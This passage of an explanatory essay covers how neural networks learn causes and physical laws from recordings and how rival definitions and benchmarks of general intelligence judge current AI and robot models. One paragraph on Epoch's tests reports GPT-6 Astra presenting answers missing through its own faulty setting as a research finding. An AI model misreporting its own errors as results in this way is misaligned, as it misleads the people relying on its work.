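They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't include distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

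The network had a harder task than this comparison suggests. The formula includes the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the positions because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. But the distance can be inferred from the positions, and the formulas got that wrong too.

The difference between fitting an ellipse to a planet's orbit and knowing the force behind it matters when something disturbs the planet. Newton's law predicts that if a collision halved the speed of a planet on a circular orbit, the planet would swing in to a seventh of its former distance from the sun. A curve fitted to the earlier orbit would still predict the old circle.

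*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, explains much of what had gone wrong. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with nothing to indicate which labels were neighbours. Training only partly made up for this, and a network that can't measure distance well can't learn how force depends on it. On a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that the network learned to handle its own errors. The network then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well.

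To get the force, they let the network see only the last two positions. For a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two positions supply everything here except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so the network has to compute it. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. The table gives R², which measures how accurately a probe could read each quantity from the network, where 1 is perfect.

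| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a hundred positions also made better long-range predictions, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing Kepler's model over Newton's. Liu and colleagues chose an input of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) also used knowledge from physics, improving planetary forecasts by training a network to predict angular momentum alongside position. In both cases people supplied a hint much smaller than the law itself, and the network learned the rest by fitting data.

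A network trained to predict a process seems to learn only as much about it as the predictions require. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello too. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This is a weakness in a robot policy, because details that made no difference in the recordings may matter when something changes.

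### When recordings are enough

Recordings can show the effect of an action if they include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result, as fragility did in the grasping example. Someone also has to know that these factors influenced the action rather than resulted from it. The recordings must also include each action in each kind of case. If nobody ever grips a fragile object firmly, for example, they can't show what would happen if someone did. If the operators choose their actions at random, the factors that would otherwise influence their choices don't need to be recorded.

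Text can also supply causal information by reporting the results of experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental data don't become observational when we read them in a paper instead of doing the experiment. A language model trained on reports of medical trials learns passively, but from the results of other people's interventions.

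Explanations can teach a policy which feature matters when examples alone don't. Lampinen and colleagues trained policies to pick the odd object out when it differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the examples couldn't show which difference mattered. The policies also learned to predict a written explanation. Later, when one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, policies that had learned explanations about shape generally chose the object with the odd shape. A robot might likewise learn what matters in a demonstration from an operator who says "I'm holding this gently because it's fragile".

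A system has to act for itself when the recordings leave out a common cause and nobody has explained it, or when it meets something that works in an unfamiliar way. For example, if a fridge's handle gives no clue which way the door opens, a robot can't work it out from general knowledge of fridges and has to pull one side to find out.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system can learn to experiment by imitation. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used five linked quantities, A to E, and changed the links in every episode. An expert program set each quantity in turn, observed the effect on the others, then used what it had found to make one quantity as large as possible. They trained a policy only by behaviour cloning from these episodes.

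In the training data, changing D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test E depended mainly on D. The policy discovered this new link in its own trials and scored close to the best possible result, whereas reproducing the causal links in its training data would have failed. Its choices matched the expert's better than rules based on correlations did. In a version with ten quantities, it experimented on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even in combinations absent from its training. A language model trained only to predict text also managed a related task from four worked examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

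This is strong evidence that learning from recordings does not limit a system to the causes in those recordings. It is also consistent with Pearl's view on one point, because the policy learned from the data how to experiment but had to intervene to find the new link. The experiments were small, with simple networks of causes, practically unlimited demonstrations and an expert that always followed much the same procedure.

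Torne and colleagues report something similar on a real robot. They recorded operators opening fridges without knowing which way the door would open, so the operators sometimes had to try again. After training on these recordings, a robot with a memory was much better than one without at changing its approach after a failed pull.

Language models can also plan less routine experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A model chose where to release particles, saw noisy measurements of their paths, and then had to submit an explanation and a program that predicted new paths. The strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five. The two best models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones, a step towards the robot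 scientist that Pearl asked for in 2018. They often failed when a world contained something hidden, such as invisible particles. GPT-5.5 predicted the paths most accurately but solved fewer worlds than Claude, because it tended to adjust an early formula instead of reconsidering it.

### Boxes with hidden wiring

The two sides disagree about whether a policy made by fitting can find the right cause by trying things, and then use it in a new situation. An experiment could test this with boxes that have four coloured switches and a locked lid. Hidden wiring determines which switch opens each box's lid, and once the lid opens, a lamp beside that switch stays lit. In the demonstrations, operators press each switch once, close the lid and open it again with a single press. The red switch doesn't open the lid in any of the training boxes.

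The first test would mix familiar boxes with ones that only the red switch can open. A policy that copied the operators' usual choices would never press red on its final attempt, and a policy that guessed would open about a quarter of the boxes. A policy that had learned to use the results of its own trials would open nearly all of them. As a control, the researchers would sometimes prevent the robot from trying the switches first. If it still did better than guessing, the camera images must contain some clue about which switch opens the box.

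Next, the researchers would light the lamp beside the wrong switch by hand after the robot had finished its trials. The lamp plays the same role as the brake light in the earlier example. The policy should press the switch that opened the lid, whichever lamp is lit.

The third test comes closest to the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem. After the robot's trials, someone would tell it that the wires to two of the switches had been swapped. The training data would include such swaps, but never between switches of the two colours used in the test. A policy that had learned only to repeat what worked would press the old switch, while one with a usable causal model would press the other without another trial.

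The researchers would train some policies on a few wirings and others on many, using the same number of demonstrations, and would start some of each group from a pretrained model. If all the policies failed the tests, even those trained on many wirings, that would be good evidence for the critics' view. If policies trained from scratch passed once the wirings were varied enough, they would have learned to find and use causes by fitting data. If only the pretrained policies passed, the result would also fit Pearl's present view that such systems get their causal knowledge from people.

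## What would count as general intelligence

A robot that passed every test with the boxes would have learned to find causes and use them, but people could still disagree about whether it was generally intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the best-known definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are anything at all, anything people can do, or only the things that matter. The same machine can therefore count as generally intelligent under one definition and not under another.

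### Adding up what a system can do

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the widest definition, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum:

intelligence of π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and V is the average reward it earns in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

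Suppose there were only three environments: a repeating pattern to predict (3 bits), a maze (6 bits) and chess (12 bits). Their weights would be 1/8, 1/64 and 1/4096. A program that always won at chess and failed at everything else would score 0.0002. One that earned 0.8 on the pattern, 0.5 in the maze and 0.1 at chess would score 0.108, more than 400 times as much.

A system scores higher on the formula by doing well in more environments, but mainly simple ones. Any program that simulated a real kitchen would be enormously long, so learning to cook in that kitchen would add practically nothing to the score. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find the shortest program in every case.

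Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. But Legg and Hutter's formula scores systems on a scale and doesn't require them to do well everywhere. The theorem also treats all problems as equally likely, while the formula gives some more weight than others. A more serious problem, which Legg and Hutter acknowledged, is that it is hard to measure anything with the formula.

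Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical scale in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that it separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one beats everyone. To count as general, a system must reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level.

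Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, applied a similar standard to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in One Useful Thing, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as performing as well as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this standard, falling short because it is still well behind people in parts of many tasks.

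Few people would meet either standard. A good accountant may be better than the median accountant, but not better than the median translator at translating or the median programmer at programming.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, rather than many specialists. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities worth 10% each, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. More than half of the 43 points it lost were for memory.

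An average like this can hide a missing ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a family of averages in which high scores make up less for low ones. One of these is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It would lower GPT-5's overall score from 57% to zero because its memory score is zero.

The argument for such a strict rule is that a person with an extreme deficiency in one area usually has trouble functioning. But a deaf mathematician who scored zero for hearing would also score zero overall. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Anyone who thinks GPT-5's memory problems meant it wasn't intelligent has to explain why Molaison was intelligent despite his memory loss.

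### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

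where difficulty means how far the task differs from what the system has met before. If two robots learn to open a new kind of jar equally well, one from a single demonstration and the other from a hundred, the first looks more intelligent. But if its pretraining data were full of such jars, its prior knowledge was larger, and the advantage shrinks or disappears. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so a robot loses nothing for having read about the Congress of Vienna.

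In practice, nobody can measure how much relevant knowledge a trained network contains. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles avoid this problem by using only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting, in combinations that should be new to everyone. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, has had to replace them more and more often.

The first version lasted about five years before o3 mostly solved it. The best entry in a 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 95% on the second version for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The contest entries had far less computing power than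 these models, so the jump from 24% somewhat overstates the progress.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The boxes with hidden wiring would test a similar kind of learning. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its own reasoning it could keep.

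OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this choice. In the official set-up, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI preferred to run it with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game. ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for every company's models, but it now reports both kinds of score. The higher score, with the reasoning kept, seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget what they were thinking after each move, but the lower one is better evidence of whether a model can decide for itself what to write down.

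ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In the set-up that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it was clearly more efficient than a typical successful player. Its notes show that it did this by turning each game into a compact code of its own for objects, rules and planned moves, so that a few symbols recorded which part to extend and which to shorten.

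ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and says that it did not. This weakens Chollet's view that a trained network is a store of old programs, because a player can't retrieve rules that it has to discover. He could answer that Astra is not a frozen network giving an answer in one pass. Developers might also have trained the model on the public games or similar ones, which would add relevant prior knowledge that counting actions doesn't measure.

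ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. Before any model did well, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can't be accused of changing its standard in response to the results. But this also means that the test can rule out general intelligence but can't confirm it.

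### Adaptability in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, would drop general intelligence as a goal. They argue that people are specialised in what their ancestors needed to survive, rather than general, and don't notice the tasks they can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered one of the greatest chess players ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that beats him is no longer hard to write.

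Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that his critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues, with Elon Musk's backing, that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and in practice handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because only Hassabis is describing a brain without limits on these resources.

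They propose a different target, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. This resembles Chollet's measure, except that it doesn't use human performance as the standard. They don't specify what makes a task useful, which tasks a system should learn, or how fast it must learn them to succeed. Until someone specifies these, their proposal is as hard to apply as the definitions they reject as impossible to assess.

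They also predict that specialists will outperform general systems, and doubt that one system with limited resources could fold both proteins and laundry and match a specialist at either. Results in robotics already provide some evidence against this. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, the general-purpose Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and beat most systems built specifically to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved even on robot tasks for which it had no explicit training, and an employee as saying that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". Some specialists still did better, and a simulation is easier than a real kitchen, but broad training evidently didn't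 prevent the model from becoming good at a narrow task.

Sutton also puts learning ahead of stored skill. According to *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026), he argued in August 2026 that the next advance will come from agents that keep learning from the world they work in, rather than from more human-made data. The world is far bigger than any training set, so a useful agent has to learn from whatever it encounters.

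One household robot might succeed 90% of the time and never change, while another starts at 70% but halves its failure rate every month. A test on delivery day would favour the first, although after two months the second would succeed 92.5% of the time.

Harvey points out that GEN-1.5's learning from a single demonstration does not meet Sutton's standard, because the model loses the skill once the demonstration is no longer in its input. Briefly fine-tuning the model comes closer, but an engineer has to start it. To meet the standard, a robot would have to notice that a particular drawer sticks, remember this the next week, and not get worse at opening other drawers.

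Sutton's argument is strongest for such local facts, which no training set could contain. It is weaker for general skills, since a robot that can combine what it knows about fridges, handles and floors doesn't need to have seen every combination of them. Sutton's critics could also object that continual learning makes testing less useful, because a factory that tested its robot in March would be using a different policy by June.

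### Getting it right every time

A system can pass a demanding test and still fail at something easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average when they had to get every variant right on repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

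If each model makes four attempts at each variant, it must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass about 61% of families. The leading models passed many more than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions.

Most of the blind spots are visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving the picture, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of the wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that ordinary people answer reliably, found consistent weaknesses of the same sort. These faults are serious for a robot, which has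 to know where things are before it can reach for them.

The results alone don't show that the models do worse than people. A person who got one answer in a hundred wrong at random would get 16 in a row right about 85% of the time, almost exactly the average of the five best models. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The exam is good for finding blind spots, but it can't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

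Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying, whereas a competent researcher would probably have checked the settings first.

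The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor.

Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it and the staff now partly automate it. If a test drops every task the models master, they will always fail it, so the 82% matters more than the absence of passes. The employees would also struggle with one another's jobs. A graphic designer, for example, might make an excellent chart but plan an experiment poorly.

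### The same machines under each standard

The table applies these standards to the strongest language models and to robot models such as π0.7 and GEN-1.5. Some entries are judgements, because nobody has run the relevant test on every system.

| Standard | Frontier language model | Leading robot model | One educated adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | No pass mark, but probably ahead of the robot model | No pass mark | No pass mark |
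| Morris and colleagues: "competent" at most non-physical tasks | Close, perhaps already there | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities | Not in 2025 (57%) | No | Yes, if no ability is missing |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | In ARC-AGI-3's games; not shown elsewhere | Not shown | Yes, for most skills |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to exceed people at any task | In some fields, such as mathematics | No | No |
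| Sutton: keeps learning in use | Mostly through notes | Mostly when engineers retrain it | Yes |
| Hong: Epoch's employee standard | No (82% at best) | No | In their own job |

Robots and language models fare most differently on Morris and colleagues' scale, which leaves out physical tasks. A robot gets no credit for folding a shirt, and a language model isn't marked down for being unable to. An adult who fails their standard easily meets Sutton's, whereas a language model comes closer to meeting theirs than Sutton's.

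π0.7 can do some new household tasks and GEN-1.5 can learn from one demonstration, but neither ability fits neatly under a standard that people wrote with language models or whole human beings in mind.

### Whether physical skill is required

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. This is reasonable when judging a paralysed person, and it agrees with what Chen and colleagues say about Hawking. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues is slightly inconsistent, though, because its speed tests include moving a mouse pointer.

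Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions that cover only cognitive tasks, and mention a test that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested. A machine passes if it can go into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. Most people would pass, but Stephen Hawking would have failed because he was paralyzed.

Robot experiments can separate mental ability from the limits of the hardware. π0.7 and the human operators folded shirts with the same unfamiliar robot arms, so the hardware can't explain a difference in their results. If a person can steer a robot through making coffee and a model can't, then the model lacks some mental ability, such as judging distances or planning a grip. Fable 5.2's scores on a simulated robot suggest that this ability needn't come from a separate kind of system.

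So a fair test of general intelligence could, but need not, include physical tasks, provided people and machines used the same cameras and arms. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, including physical ones, but ARC Prize's games don't test physical skills.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Chen and colleagues call language models generally intelligent because the models can hold a literate conversation and perform at an expert level. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57% across ten abilities. The two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about the label, because Chen's group accepts competence at almost all cognitive tasks as enough, while Hendrycks's group requires all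 ten abilities.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recommends agreeing on a definition of AGI before arguing about whether a system meets it. It notes that the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI if the standard is a well-educated adult, because they would have to match that adult across the whole profile of abilities. It also notes that this standard doesn't say whether a system may rely on people to prompt it.

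Gary Marcus, one of the critics who answered Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, also co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. He evidently doesn't rule out measuring general intelligence or a machine having it. He disagrees with Chen and colleagues partly about how high the standard should be.

Some disagreements about general intelligence are about facts rather than the meaning of the term. Whether a model can store a memory for a month is a factual question, though whether written notes count as memory is partly a matter of definition. Whether Astra would play an entirely new type of game as well as it plays ARC-AGI-3 is also a factual question, and a more important one, because models have scored very low on each ARC test so far until better models beat it. That took about five years for the first test, less than a year and a half for the second, and about six months for the third.

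People who credit the models with general ability would say the models are getting better at learning, while sceptics would say developers are getting better at preparing for tests. Models' scores on the day a new type of test comes out would help decide between these explanations, provided ordinary people could pass the test at the first attempt and no developer had seen anything like it. If new models scored near the human level straight away on several such tests, the sceptics' explanation would fail. If they kept starting near zero and catching up months later, "general" would be a poor description of what they had learned, however high their scores eventually rose.

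Other critics have raised narrower objections that more limited results could answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on models that stayed confident when they had little evidence, so a model that withheld judgement as readily as people do would remove their best example. Goldfeder and colleagues should give up their preference for specialists if general models began to beat the best dedicated systems at controlling both real and simulated robots.

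The most useful test for robots would give a person and a model the same robot arms and cameras, and the same single demonstration of a movement new to both. If the model learned as quickly as the person across many such movements, the main remaining objection to calling it a general learner would be how much pretraining it needed.
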